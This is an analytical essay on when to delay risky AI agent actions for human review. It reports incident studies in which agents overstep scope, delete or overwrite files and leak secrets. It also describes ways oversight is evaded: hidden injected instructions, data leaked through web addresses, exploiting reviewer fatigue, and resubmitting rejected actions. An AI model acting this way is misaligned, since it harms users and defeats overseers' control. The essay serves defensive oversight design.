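If 95 per cent of the expected loss comes from the risky class and the system recognises 80 per cent of those actions, a selective delay keeps 76 per cent (0.95 × 0.80) of the protection that a blanket delay gives. If the expected loss is \$100,000 and people cancel half of the harmful actions they check, a blanket delay saves \$50,000 and a selective one saves \$38,000. Most of the gap comes from poor recognition. Perfect recognition would raise the share kept to 95 per cent, while expanding the risky class to cover all the harm would raise it only to 80 per cent.

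Strictly, $r$ should weight each action by the loss it would cause, because missing one \$10,000 payment is worse than missing ten \$10 ones.

### How much of the harm is hard to undo

Nobody seems to have measured $s$ in money, but public accident reports give a rough idea. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 207 of which described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Of those 207 cases, among the ones with a known outcome, 40 per cent were unrecoverable, 29 per cent took substantial effort to repair, and 31 per cent were easy to repair. The easy cases probably account for little of the total loss, so most of it seems to come from harm that is hard or impossible to undo.

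However, a system that delays only risky actions has to choose which ones to hold before anyone knows their outcomes. Agents overwrote files in 44 per cent of the cases, deleted them in 39 per cent and leaked secrets in 17 per cent. Some of the overwriting would have looked like routine editing, as when an agent replaced source code with placeholder text. A rule that holds deletions and outgoing data but allows all edits would cover only 56 per cent of the cases. If every case did equal damage and the system recognised 80 per cent of the covered ones, the delay would keep 45 per cent of the protection. Holding every edit would bring back much of the waiting that selective delay is meant to avoid. Saving a copy of each file before an edit protects against overwriting with much less delay.

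These reports are not a representative sample. People are more likely to post about spectacular failures, and the sample covers files but not payments or messages to customers.

In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how quickly users noticed the damage, 83 per cent noticed immediately, although people who never notice harm seldom report it. Noticing quickly is more useful in a grace period like Railway's, where the data seems to disappear at once, than in a wait before deletion, when nothing is missing yet.

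### Recognising a risky action before it runs

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that already sorts an agent's actions by risk, though it blocks the risky ones instead of delaying them. In auto mode, Claude Code can read and search files and edit those in the current project without any check. A language model judges most other actions, including shell commands, which can run any program. The model is given the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

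The check has two stages. The model first gives a quick yes or no, erring on the side of caution, then reasons at length about any action it flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the risky class accounts for 95 per cent of expected loss.

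| Check | Overreaching actions missed | Ordinary calls flagged by mistake | Share of protection a delay would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick stage only | 6.6 per cent | 8.5 per cent | 89 per cent |
| Both stages | 17 per cent | 0.4 per cent | 79 per cent |

Using both stages makes sense for blocking actions, because a mistaken block forces the agent to find another way to do its job. A mistaken delay only holds the agent up for 30 seconds, so a developer could use the quick stage alone and catch more of the risky actions. With only 52 actions, the true miss rate for both stages together could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

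These checks do much worse when users don't state a task's limits. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents jobs such as cancelling processes and deleting old files. When an agent went beyond what it was supposed to touch, Claude Code's check approved the action in 13 of 24 cases (54 per cent), Codex's in 78 of 84 (93 per cent) and Qwen Code's in 28 of 35 (80 per cent). In one case, the check approved an attempt to delete another person's files by an agent that had been asked to clean up old ones.

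The checks had little chance of catching most of these actions, because 132 of the 143 that went too far broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had seen. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating which files or processes the agent could touch, the checks approved between 8 and 26 per cent of the same actions and also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated all the jobs with these sentences included, none overstepped in 384 runs.

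A selective delay can avoid this problem by selecting actions by type. A rule that holds every deletion and cancellation works without information about whose files are involved, and would probably have held nearly all of the 143 actions. The user, who knows what the task was meant to cover, would then decide whether to allow them. But such a rule also holds every legitimate deletion.

Neither approach works if the command doesn't show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a common command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another, which has different clean-up instructions, it deletes the source code and its history.

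Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a destructive tool. With six existing safety systems, harm occurred in 35 to 94 per cent of the tasks, depending on the system. Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated environment with the network switched off, then shows a model what the command did. If the model flags the command, Caper restores the earlier state. Caper reduced harm to 7.8 per cent of the tasks and blocked only 1 per cent of harmless versions of the same commands. An enforced delay would leave time for such a trial run, but the run would miss the effects of an email or a payment, which occur only after it leaves the isolated environment.

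### A replay of recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi's replay comes closer to measuring $s \times r$ as a whole. They used recordings of 2,158 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, to work out which tool calls different rules would have held. About half the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the material an agent reads. The rest were customer service conversations.

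The attacker succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the harmful action in 29 of them. They also counted how many calls each rule would have delayed in 1,209 runs without an attack.

| Rule | Harmful actions held, out of 29 | Calls held in harmless runs, out of 8,761 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold everything | 29 | 8,761 |
| Session-aware gate | 29 | 1,904 |
| Hold anything that writes or changes data | 18 | 1,895 |
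| Hold only high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |

If all 29 attacks did equal harm and people checked each held action equally carefully, the session-aware gate would keep all of a blanket delay's protection while holding 22 per cent of harmless calls. The read/write rule would hold nearly as many harmless calls but keep 62 per cent of the protection. The high-severity rule would hold 12 per cent of harmless calls and keep 31 per cent of the protection. It held all six harmful actions in the banking tasks but none of the 14 in a simulated workplace chat, so a rule that holds only costly actions can miss those that expose information to outsiders.

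The session-aware gate held more harmful actions than the read/write rule only because it treats opening a web page as a possible leak. Opening a page looks like reading, but it also sends the page's address to whoever runs the website, and the address can contain data. For example, an attacker could tell an agent to open an address ending in a customer's phone number, then read the number in the website's log. All 11 extra actions that the gate held were in the chat tasks. When Waghmare and Sufi treated opening a web page as ordinary reading instead, the gate held 18 harmful actions, the same number as the read/write rule.

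This extra caution added few holds overall. In the harmless chat runs, the gate held 47 calls where the read/write rule held 34, but in the office tasks it held four fewer than the rule. Still, holding 22 per cent of calls is a lot for a delay meant for a small class of actions. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent completed its task, only 119 would have had no holds.

A perfect score on 29 attacks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a rule that misses up to 12 per cent of attacks could plausibly achieve it, even if the attacks were independent of one another. In every attack, the agent was following an attacker's hidden instructions, so the replay did not test whether the rule catches the agent's honest mistakes. Nobody reviewed the held actions, so we also don't know how many a person would have cancelled.

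### People stop reading what they approve

The assumption of equal attention is doubtful, because someone who checks 100 actions is likely to check each less carefully than someone who checks five. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) has the best available figures on this. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

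Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused a dangerous command, whereas auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89 per cent). Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

These results also give a direct estimate of how much protection a selective hold would keep. The testers refused 143 dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 137 of those. It also blocked 800 that the testers approved. If auto mode had only chosen which commands to hold, and the testers had judged those as carefully as before, they would have caught the same 137, or 96 per cent of their original total. But they would still have let through 87 per cent of the dangerous commands, because auto mode would have left the decision to them.

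The 89 per cent figure therefore applies to a check that can stop an action by itself. A delay would come close to that figure only if the check could also cancel the actions it holds. Another option is to use the wait to question the agent. *SEAM* (2026) describes an experiment that stopped agents one click before they confirmed a booking and asked them whether to go ahead. Their rate of confirming harmful bookings then fell by 5 to 12 percentage points, while their rate of completing harmless ones fell by less than 3 points.

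The testers' figures may not apply to delays on real work. The testers had no projects of their own at stake. Anthropic does not state whether it planted the dangerous command at a random point. People who got through 50 prompts may also have been faster and less careful from the start. Delays also work differently from prompts. Clicking yes dismisses a prompt at once, which rewards people for not reading it, whereas a delay lasts its full 30 seconds whatever the user does. But a user who ignores a delay lets the action through.

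Real users rarely refuse either. According to Anthropic, they approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93 per cent in its earlier account of auto mode. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of commands if 97 per cent were safe. However, users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. They may do so because they prefer another approach rather than because the plan is dangerous, but they must at least have read it.

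Attention can also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code, using 11,429 reviews from public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. The average number of comments per review fell by 22 per cent between people's earliest and latest reviews. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify both changes. However, reviewers who became more lenient also tended to cut their comments the most, and approval rates for human code in the same projects fell over the same months.

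### How holding fewer actions could protect more

To allow for differences in attention, let $c_B$ be the chance that people cancel a harmful action under a blanket delay and $c_S$ the chance under a selective one. The share of protection kept becomes

$$s \times r \times \frac{c_S}{c_B}$$

A selective delay protects more than a blanket one whenever this exceeds 1. With $s \times r = 0.76$, people have to be at least 1.32 times as likely to catch a harmful action under the selective delay as under the blanket one. Anthropic's testers were about 3.4 times as likely to catch one early on as they were after 50 prompts. The table applies their rates to the example.

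| Delay | State of the reviewer | Share of expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket | Fresh | 17 per cent |
| Selective | Fresh | 13 per cent |
| Blanket | After 50 checks | 5 per cent |
| Selective | After 50 checks | 4 per cent |

A blanket delay prevents more loss than a selective one when both reviewers are equally fresh or equally tired. But the reviewer under a blanket delay tires sooner. In a job of 200 actions, that reviewer reaches the fiftieth check a quarter of the way through, while a reviewer under a selective delay that holds one action in five does 40 checks in the whole job. In the last three quarters of the job, the tired reviewer under the blanket delay prevents 5 per cent of the loss, and the fresher one under the selective delay prevents up to 13 per cent.

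*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this trade-off. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes until it reached its capacity, a set number of checks, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further check, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25 checks, the reviewer let through 57 per cent of the dangerous actions when the system held all 125 actions in the test, and 42 per cent of them when it held only the riskiest 64 per cent. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 did best when the system held the riskiest 72 per cent.

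Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows only that a selective hold can do better under plausible conditions. Anthropic's testers, unlike Turan's simulated reviewer, missed most dangerous commands even when fresh. The best policy still held so many actions because Turan chose hard cases, and two thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous. In ordinary work, most actions are harmless, so the best share to hold would probably be much smaller.

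In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker exploits the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Under a policy that held 88 per cent of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40 per cent of the time. When the policy held 26 per cent, the attack did not work until there were about 100 harmless actions, but with about 250 it succeeded as often as under the stricter policy.

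People can also switch a control off, which removes its protection. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, according to Anthropic, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Nearly half have written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and most of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. In Zhong and colleagues' collection of file accidents, automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports.

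If users switched a blanket delay off in a quarter of their sessions, and expected losses were spread evenly across sessions, the delay would provide 75 per cent of its full protection. The selective delay in the example provides 76 per cent if everyone leaves it on, even without making users more attentive. Some people would surely switch it off too, but they have less reason to, and each person who leaves it on for that reason narrows the gap in protection between the two delays. A company can avoid this problem by forcing its staff to keep the delay on, but the staff then have to put up with the waiting.

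### What happened when Claude Code users switched to auto mode

Anthropic also reports on how auto mode performs in real work. Auto mode became the default on individual and team plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes it as the default on every plan in later versions.

Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, compared with 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions.

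Part of this gap may reflect the kind of work people do in each mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports interviews with Anthropic's customers, one of whom switches back to checking every action by hand when working on live systems. Manual sessions may therefore contain more work that can go badly wrong. Anthropic also compared only sessions that its safety system flagged and does not give the share flagged in each mode, so the figures don't show which mode causes more harm overall.

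Among companies on team and enterprise plans, people who use auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes for review than those who don't. This doesn't show that auto mode makes people 25 per cent more productive, because early adopters may already have been heavier users of Claude Code, and more changes need not mean more useful work. The comparison is also with prompts rather than delays, and removing delays might save less time because they end by themselves. Anthropic also sells the product and designed the comparisons. In its earlier account, Anthropic was more cautious and called auto mode a poor substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

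Some customers have made their own rules about which actions a person must check. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck about a prototype built before auto mode existed that approved actions automatically about 90 per cent of the time and sent sensitive ones to a person. The same engineer now runs auto mode for all coding but checks comments on colleagues' work before Claude Code posts them. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

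### The nearest thing to a direct trial

No published trial appears to compare a selective delay directly with a blanket one. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports a study of when users should confirm an agent's steps, but it compared confirming steps with checking only the finished result.

The closest experiment used approval prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no professional software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a \$25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve every action. Another had to approve only ten actions, which a model had selected beforehand and which included all seven overreaching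 ones. A third group wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data that allowed the assistant to act, required it to ask first or forbade the action.

| What people approved | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions stopped | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 18 | 59.6 per cent | 142 seconds |
| Ten actions chosen by a model | 10 | 53.9 per cent | 120 seconds |
| Actions that fell under their own "ask" rules | 10.9 | 39.6 per cent | 129 seconds |

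The group with ten prompts stopped 90 per cent as many overreaching actions as the group with 18, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Because the model had picked out every overreaching action, any difference had to come from how carefully people judged them. If fewer prompts had made people more careful, the group with ten should have stopped more. This counts against the argument that a selective delay would benefit from people paying more attention to each prompt.

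Yan's study is weak evidence about long sessions, because 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Anthropic measured its lowest stopping rate after 50 or more prompts. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions of mostly minor actions instead of technical commands, which may explain why they stopped far more than Anthropic's testers did.

The people who wrote their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group that had to approve every action. Yan assigned some of this group after the random assignment had ended, but the result was similar among those assigned at random. The cause is unclear, but perhaps people felt they had already dealt with the risk by writing the rules. If so, letting people set the limits of a selective delay could make them less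 careful.

Yan suggests trying a short countdown during which the user can cancel an action, but only for reversible actions. A selective delay would instead use the countdown for irreversible actions.

### Harm that builds up through permitted steps

A selective delay lets most steps through unchecked, and an agent can do damage with a series of steps that each look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead it to copy the raw invoices into a report, and a few steps later it asks to send the report to the auditor. Copying the invoices is private and easy to reverse, so a selective delay would let it through. The delay would hold the email, but the request shows only an approved recipient and an ordinary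 file name.

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each about requests like this one. Half of the requests were harmful. Each volunteer used one of four displays, and the table includes three of them.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0 per cent | 91.7 per cent | 16 seconds |
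| Full details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5 per cent | 87.5 per cent | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2 per cent | 85.8 per cent | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance. So a selective delay can still stop this kind of harm at the last step, as long as the reviewer learns what led up to that step.

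Thirty seconds may not be long enough for that. With either of the fuller displays, more than half of the decisions took longer than 30 seconds, and in those cases the email would have gone out first. The volunteers saw no countdown, and some would probably have decided faster with one. A button that extends the wait, like the one in Devin, would help people who notice that something is wrong but need more time to work out what.

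Some damage builds up gradually, with no final step that a delay could hold. If an agent ruins a report through 200 small edits, a selective delay will let them all through because each one is private and reversible. A blanket delay would hold each edit, but a person who sees them one at a time is unlikely to notice the overall effect. In the calculation, $c$ would be close to zero for such edits, so dropping the delay on them would lose little protection. Comparing the finished report with the original would be more likely to reveal the damage.

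## What a selective delay costs and how to lower it

A selective delay adds little waiting time only if few actions are risky, and the two best measurements of that share differ widely. In a study of how people use agents, Anthropic had Claude judge each of 998,481 tool calls that agents made through its public API, which connects other companies' software to Claude. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded runs, the session-aware gate held 22 per cent of the calls in harmless runs.

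The slowdown formula turns these shares into waiting time. The table uses the same job as before, with 100 actions in ten minutes and a 30-second delay.

| Actions held | Share of actions | Time added | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, according to Anthropic | 0.8 per cent | 24 seconds | 1.04 |
| High-severity, in the replay | 12.4 per cent | 6.2 minutes | 1.62 |
| Session-aware gate, in the replay | 21.7 per cent | 10.9 minutes | 2.09 |
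| All | 100 per cent | 50 minutes | 6 |

At Anthropic's share, the delay makes the average job 4 per cent longer. At the gate's share, it more than doubles the job.

### Why the two shares differ

The 0.8 per cent comes from almost a million calls, so chance hardly affects it, but the labels might be wrong. Claude assigned them, and for privacy reasons Anthropic could not read the calls to check, although it compared the labels with internal data where possible. If Claude missed half of the irreversible actions, the true share would be 1.6 per cent and the delay would still add only 48 seconds.

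Anthropic also could not tell which calls belonged to the same job, so the figure excludes harm that builds up over several steps. Some of the calls were probably simulations, such as trades that nobody executed. 80 per cent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, so companies may already have kept the most dangerous tools away from their agents.

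The two measurements cover different kinds of work. Software engineering made up nearly half of Anthropic's calls, and a coding agent spends much of its time reading and editing files and running tests. In the replay, about nine in ten of the harmless runs were customer service conversations, where the agent often has to change a booking or an order.

Anthropic counted only irreversible actions as risky, whereas the gate also held actions that someone could compensate for or reverse with outside help. A delay that covers costly and externally visible actions would hold more than 0.8 per cent of actions.

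A looser definition gives a much higher share. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 tools built for the Model Context Protocol and counted every tool that directly changes something outside the model, including file editors. Their share of use rose from 27 per cent in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, so the 65 per cent is not a share of calls, but a rule that delayed every call to these tools could be close to a blanket delay. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a computer, and it is hard to tell from such a tool's name what a particular call will do.

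Job length alone might explain the whole gap. The harmless runs in the replay averaged only seven calls, of which the gate held 1.57. If a job of 200 actions also had 1.57 holds, the share held would be 0.8 per cent. Anthropic sampled individual calls, which gives long coding jobs more weight. Developers can therefore predict how much time a delay will add more reliably by counting the risky actions per job in their own records, because a percentage from someone else's agents could be wrong by a factor of 20 or more.

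### Few risky actions, many interrupted jobs

The 24-second wait is an average across jobs, each of which has no hold, one 30-second hold, or several. If every action had the same independent 0.8 per cent chance of being risky, 45 per cent of 100-action jobs would have no hold, 36 per cent would have one and 19 per cent would have more. More than half the jobs would therefore stop at least once, even though over 99 per cent of actions ran immediately. In practice, risky actions probably cluster in certain jobs, so fewer jobs would stop, but some would stop often.

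The share of jobs with a hold matters more to users than the share of actions held, because they can leave a job unattended only if it has no hold. A hold protects nothing unless somebody looks during its 30 seconds. Users who don't know which jobs will stop have to stay nearby for all of them or be called back from other work, which can take minutes even when the decision takes seconds.

By this measure, the rules in the replay look disruptive. The session-aware gate stopped 85 per cent of the successful harmless runs at least once. The high-severity rule held far fewer actions but still stopped 59 per cent of those runs at least once.

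Holds add little to the length of a long job, but they still interrupt it. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *TomasuLLM* that agents on a benchmark of very long coding tasks took 266 actions on average and spent more than two and a half hours running tools. If 0.8 per cent of actions were held, such a job would have about two holds, which would lengthen it by less than 1 per cent. But if each action were equally likely to be held, 88 per cent of these jobs would have at least one hold.

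### Why the last step usually adds its full delay

The risky action often comes last because it delivers the work. An agent writes a report and then sends it, or builds a web page and then publishes it. The agent can't take this step until the rest is done, and it has nothing else to do during a hold, so the hold delays the result by the full 30 seconds. This hardly matters if the recipient reads the report an hour later. It matters more if the agent has to publish the page before it can test it, because the test has to wait too.

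Even software designed to run steps out of order cannot avoid this wait. In TomasuLLM, one model predicts what a coding agent will do next and runs those actions early in isolated copies of the files. The system uses a result only if the agent requests the same action and the files it depends on have not changed. This made agents 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast on three benchmarks. At 1.31 times the speed, a ten-minute job would finish more than two minutes sooner, enough to make up for four 30-second holds. However, Yu and colleagues exclude irreversible actions and final submissions from early execution, so those still run in order. The agent also has to redo any work done on an out-of-date file.

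The last step is also the most worth checking. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) planted errors in over 100 workflows for reasoning, mathematics and coding. Errors in the last step damaged the result most because no later step could correct them. Errors in the first step were the next most damaging, since a misunderstood instruction affects everything that follows.

### Carrying on while an action waits

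Developers can reduce the cost of the remaining holds in four main ways. Suppose an agent organises a conference in 100 actions, 22 of which are risky: two hotel bookings, eight emails to outside speakers, six messages to colleagues and six changes to shared files. Later steps need the booking confirmations but not the results of the other 20 risky actions. The last of the 100 actions is an email to a speaker. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

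| Change | Separate holds | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| None: the agent stops at every hold | 22 | 11 minutes |
| The agent carries on with independent work | 22 | 1.5 minutes |
| All 14 messages wait together at the end | 9 | 1.5 minutes |
| The harness saves copies of the files instead of holding the changes | 3 | 1.5 minutes |
| Messages to colleagues go out at once | 3 | 1.5 minutes |

If the agent carries on working during a delay, it avoids nearly all the waiting. Only the two bookings and the last email still hold up the job, and the agent may find something else to do while the bookings are delayed. The other three changes save the user's attention, which carrying on does not.

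An agent can go further and continue as if a held action will be approved. Ro and colleagues did something similar with automatic checks. Their system ran later steps while another model checked an earlier one, and discarded the later work if the check changed the earlier result too much. This cut workflow time by up to 48.7 per cent compared with waiting for each check. The approach works best when checks rarely change results. In coding, mathematics and instruction-following tasks, most checking methods left more than 60 per cent of answers unchanged, but in tasks that used tools, some left as few as 10 per cent unchanged.

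When the user cancels the held action, the agent has to redo whatever depended on it. *Revisable by Design* tested how much work is lost when a user changes the plan partway through a job. Its method finds the earliest completed action that conflicts with the new instruction and reverses or compensates for the actions from there on. This removes the conflict while keeping the good work done before it. The tests used DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools for jobs such as planning an event or a trip.

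| How the agent handled the change | Completed actions thrown away | Total steps | Tokens | Quality, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went back to the first conflict | 0.78 | 27.6 | 136,800 | 3.07 |
| Restarted the job | 11.41 | 30.2 | 116,600 | 3.17 |
| Knew about the change from the start | 0 | 18.0 | 77,100 | 3.79 |

Restarting wasted 14.6 times as many steps as going back to the first conflict, and the small difference in quality could be due to chance. But going back reduced the total number of steps by only 9 per cent and used 17 per cent more tokens, so it saved much less time and money than the drop in wasted steps suggests.

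In the last row, learning about the change late added about ten steps, or one minute at six seconds per step. Waiting adds 30 seconds every time, so by this rough estimate carrying on saves time on average unless the user is more likely than not to cancel. In Anthropic's two accounts, users refuse 3 or 7 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. If they cancelled held actions at those rates, carrying on would lose about two to four seconds per hold on average. This applies only if the agent sticks to work it can undo. As *Revisable by Design* points out, planning cannot reverse an irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction.

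### When a pause does not hold everything

Letting an agent keep working during a delay can also weaken the protection. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. Five can pause before an action for a person's approval, but in all five the pause stopped only one branch of the work. If the agent had started another action in parallel, that action went through while the person was still deciding.

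The conference agent might ask to cancel a speaker's hotel room and, in parallel, email the speaker that the room is gone. The user could reject the cancellation too late to stop the email. Letting parallel work continue is useful when the other action is harmless, so the harness needs to check each parallel action separately. It should also link actions that only make sense together, so that rejecting one also stops the other.

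How often this happens depends on the task. Khan used the LangGraph framework to run four models on three tasks that tend to trigger the problem. An action went through during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, ranging from none of 300 with a DeepSeek model to 133 of 300 with GPT-4o. On ordinary customer service tasks from a benchmark, the models Khan tested mostly made changes one at a time. However, 39 per cent of the benchmark's retail tasks and 30 per cent of its airline tasks require at least two changes. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs that combined two such actions, like releasing a program and notifying people about it, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs.

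Pausing could also make an action happen twice. When LangGraph resumed after an approval, it reran the interrupted step from the beginning, including any action the agent had already taken in that step. If that action was a payment, the customer would pay twice. Three of the other frameworks avoided this by recording which work was complete.

Khan's solution routes every action with an external effect through a gate outside the framework. In 1,200 runs, the gate let no action through during a pause, while unrelated branches kept running. It added about a millisecond per change, negligible next to a 30-second hold. But the gate works only if no tool can bypass it, so a developer who forgets to connect one tool leaves that tool's actions unchecked.

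### Collecting outward actions into one hold

The conference agent can write its 14 messages as it goes and queue them for a single hold at the end. The user then checks once instead of 14 times, and can compare the messages with each other and with the finished plan. If the plan changes before then, the agent can rewrite the messages before any are sent. *Revisable by Design* also recommends postponing irreversible steps.

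But 30 seconds for 14 messages leaves about two seconds to read each one, which is too short. A longer final hold would help, and a single two-minute hold would still take much less time than 14 separate 30-second holds if the agent had to stop for each. Messages the agent wrote early may also be out of date by the end. Some actions, such as the hotel bookings, can't wait until the end, because the agent needs the hotel's confirmation before it can tell speakers where they are staying.

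Collecting holds into one saves less time in short jobs. The harmless runs in the replay had 1.57 holds on average, which would add 47 seconds if the agent waited at each one. Combining the holds in each run would lower the average to about 25 seconds, but the same 85 per cent of runs would still stop.

### Saving a copy first

If the harness saves a copy of a file before the agent changes it, the change can be reversed and the agent needn't wait. When Waghmare and Sufi simulated this in the replay for changes that added text to private files, the number of holds in harmless runs fell only from 1,904 to 1,903. Most of those runs were customer service conversations, where restoring a file can't reverse a refund. Saved copies should help much more in coding, where agents edit files all the time.

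The main drawback is that restoring a copy can destroy later work, as happened when Waghmare and Sufi restored whole files that a colleague had since edited. The same problem occurred in Git when an agent committed a change, a colleague committed another, and they ran Git's usual command to undo the last commit. The command removed the colleague's commit from the branch's history and left the agent's in place. Checking first for newer commits prevented this, but a person then had to sort out the agent's mistake. A saved copy therefore spares the user a 30-second hold but may take more of somebody's time later, though only if the agent has made a mistake.

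### Exempting trusted recipients

The conference agent's messages to colleagues are visible to other people but stay within the company, where mistakes are usually easy to correct. If the user exempts these messages, only the eight emails to outside speakers remain in the final hold, and the user has nearly four seconds for each instead of two.

Nobody seems to have measured how many holds a list of approved destinations would remove in practice. Waghmare and Sufi left their gate's list empty in the replay. They did test treating every web visit as ordinary reading, which is roughly what approving every website would do. The gate then missed 11 of the 29 harmful actions, yet holds in harmless runs fell only from 1,904 to 1,891. Approving email recipients could remove more holds, especially for agents that mostly write to the same few people.

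If messages to trusted recipients skip the delay, an agent can still send them something they shouldn't see. It might send a colleague another employee's salary details, or write to a company mailing list that includes contractors. An attacker who has taken over a trusted account would also benefit from the exemption. A safer rule would consider what the message contains as well as who receives it. For example, it could let meeting times go to colleagues at once but hold any message with an attachment. Such a rule is harder to write and has to be kept up to date.

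### What happens to legitimate actions

A gate that blocks legitimate actions can do more harm than one that delays them, because the job may fail. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for agents that share a memory. If one agent mistakenly notes that an order qualifies for a refund, another agent may pay it. MemTX treats each new note as a draft until it passes a series of checks, and blocks irreversible actions while certain drafts are pending. It tells the agent why an action was blocked, and the agent can try again after resolving the problem.

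Li and colleagues tested MemTX on 90 cases, including 30 harmless ones to detect unnecessary blocking. Across five models, it allowed 93.3 to 97.8 per cent of legitimate actions. Competing systems without such a gate allowed about the same share, so the gate itself probably blocked few legitimate actions.

A stricter version of the gate also hides notes that have not passed every check, and allows an irreversible action only if at least one note has passed. Li and colleagues applied it either to every task or only to tasks whose instructions named an irreversible tool. When the memory was new and few notes had passed, applying it to every task made agents fail 13 to 17 more of 56 especially hard cases. With the selective version, four of the five models did at least as well on these cases as without the stricter gate, though the weakest failed six more. On the 90 main cases, the selective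 version reduced successes by at most four. Once the memory held enough checked notes, the four stronger models lost almost no successes under either version.

These figures don't predict the effect of a 30-second delay, because they count failed tasks instead of waiting time and come from cases Li and colleagues designed. But the selective version chose its tasks using only the wording of the instructions. A harness could do the same when a job starts and tell the user whether to expect a hold. Users could then leave jobs with no expected hold to run. However, the instructions won't always mention the tools an agent ends up using.

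The tests also showed that an agent can get around the checks by resubmitting rejected items. MemTX correctly rejected some out-of-date notes but no longer flagged them as out of date when the agent submitted them again. Similarly, if a user cancels an agent's email, the agent could reword it slightly and send it again. Khan's gate records rejected actions and blocks them if the agent resubmits them, but it might treat a reworded email as new. After a cancellation, the harness should therefore hold any similar action and show the user what they cancelled, even if the recipient is on the trusted list.

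## Selective delays on bank transfers

Banks already delay some transfers and let the rest through at once. A transfer resembles the agent actions that a selective delay targets, because it takes seconds and the payer can rarely get the money back. Banks record the amount of every transfer, and many victims report what they lost, so there are better figures on the harm from transfers than on the harm from agents.

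These delays target authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Identity checks don't help because the victims log in and confirm the payment themselves.

### India's proposed one-hour hold

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), proposed a one-hour hold on certain transfers in its discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (April 2026). According to the paper, reported digital payment frauds in India rose from 260,000 in 2021 to 2.8 million in 2025, and the sums involved from 5.5 billion to 229 billion rupees.

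The hold would apply when a person or small firm sends more than 10,000 rupees (about \$100) to another person or small firm. The payer's bank would provisionally debit the money and keep it for an hour, during which the payer could cancel for any reason. If the payment looked unusual, the bank could explain why and ask the payer to confirm again. This is a grace period, like Gmail's undo button, with an extra check by the bank.

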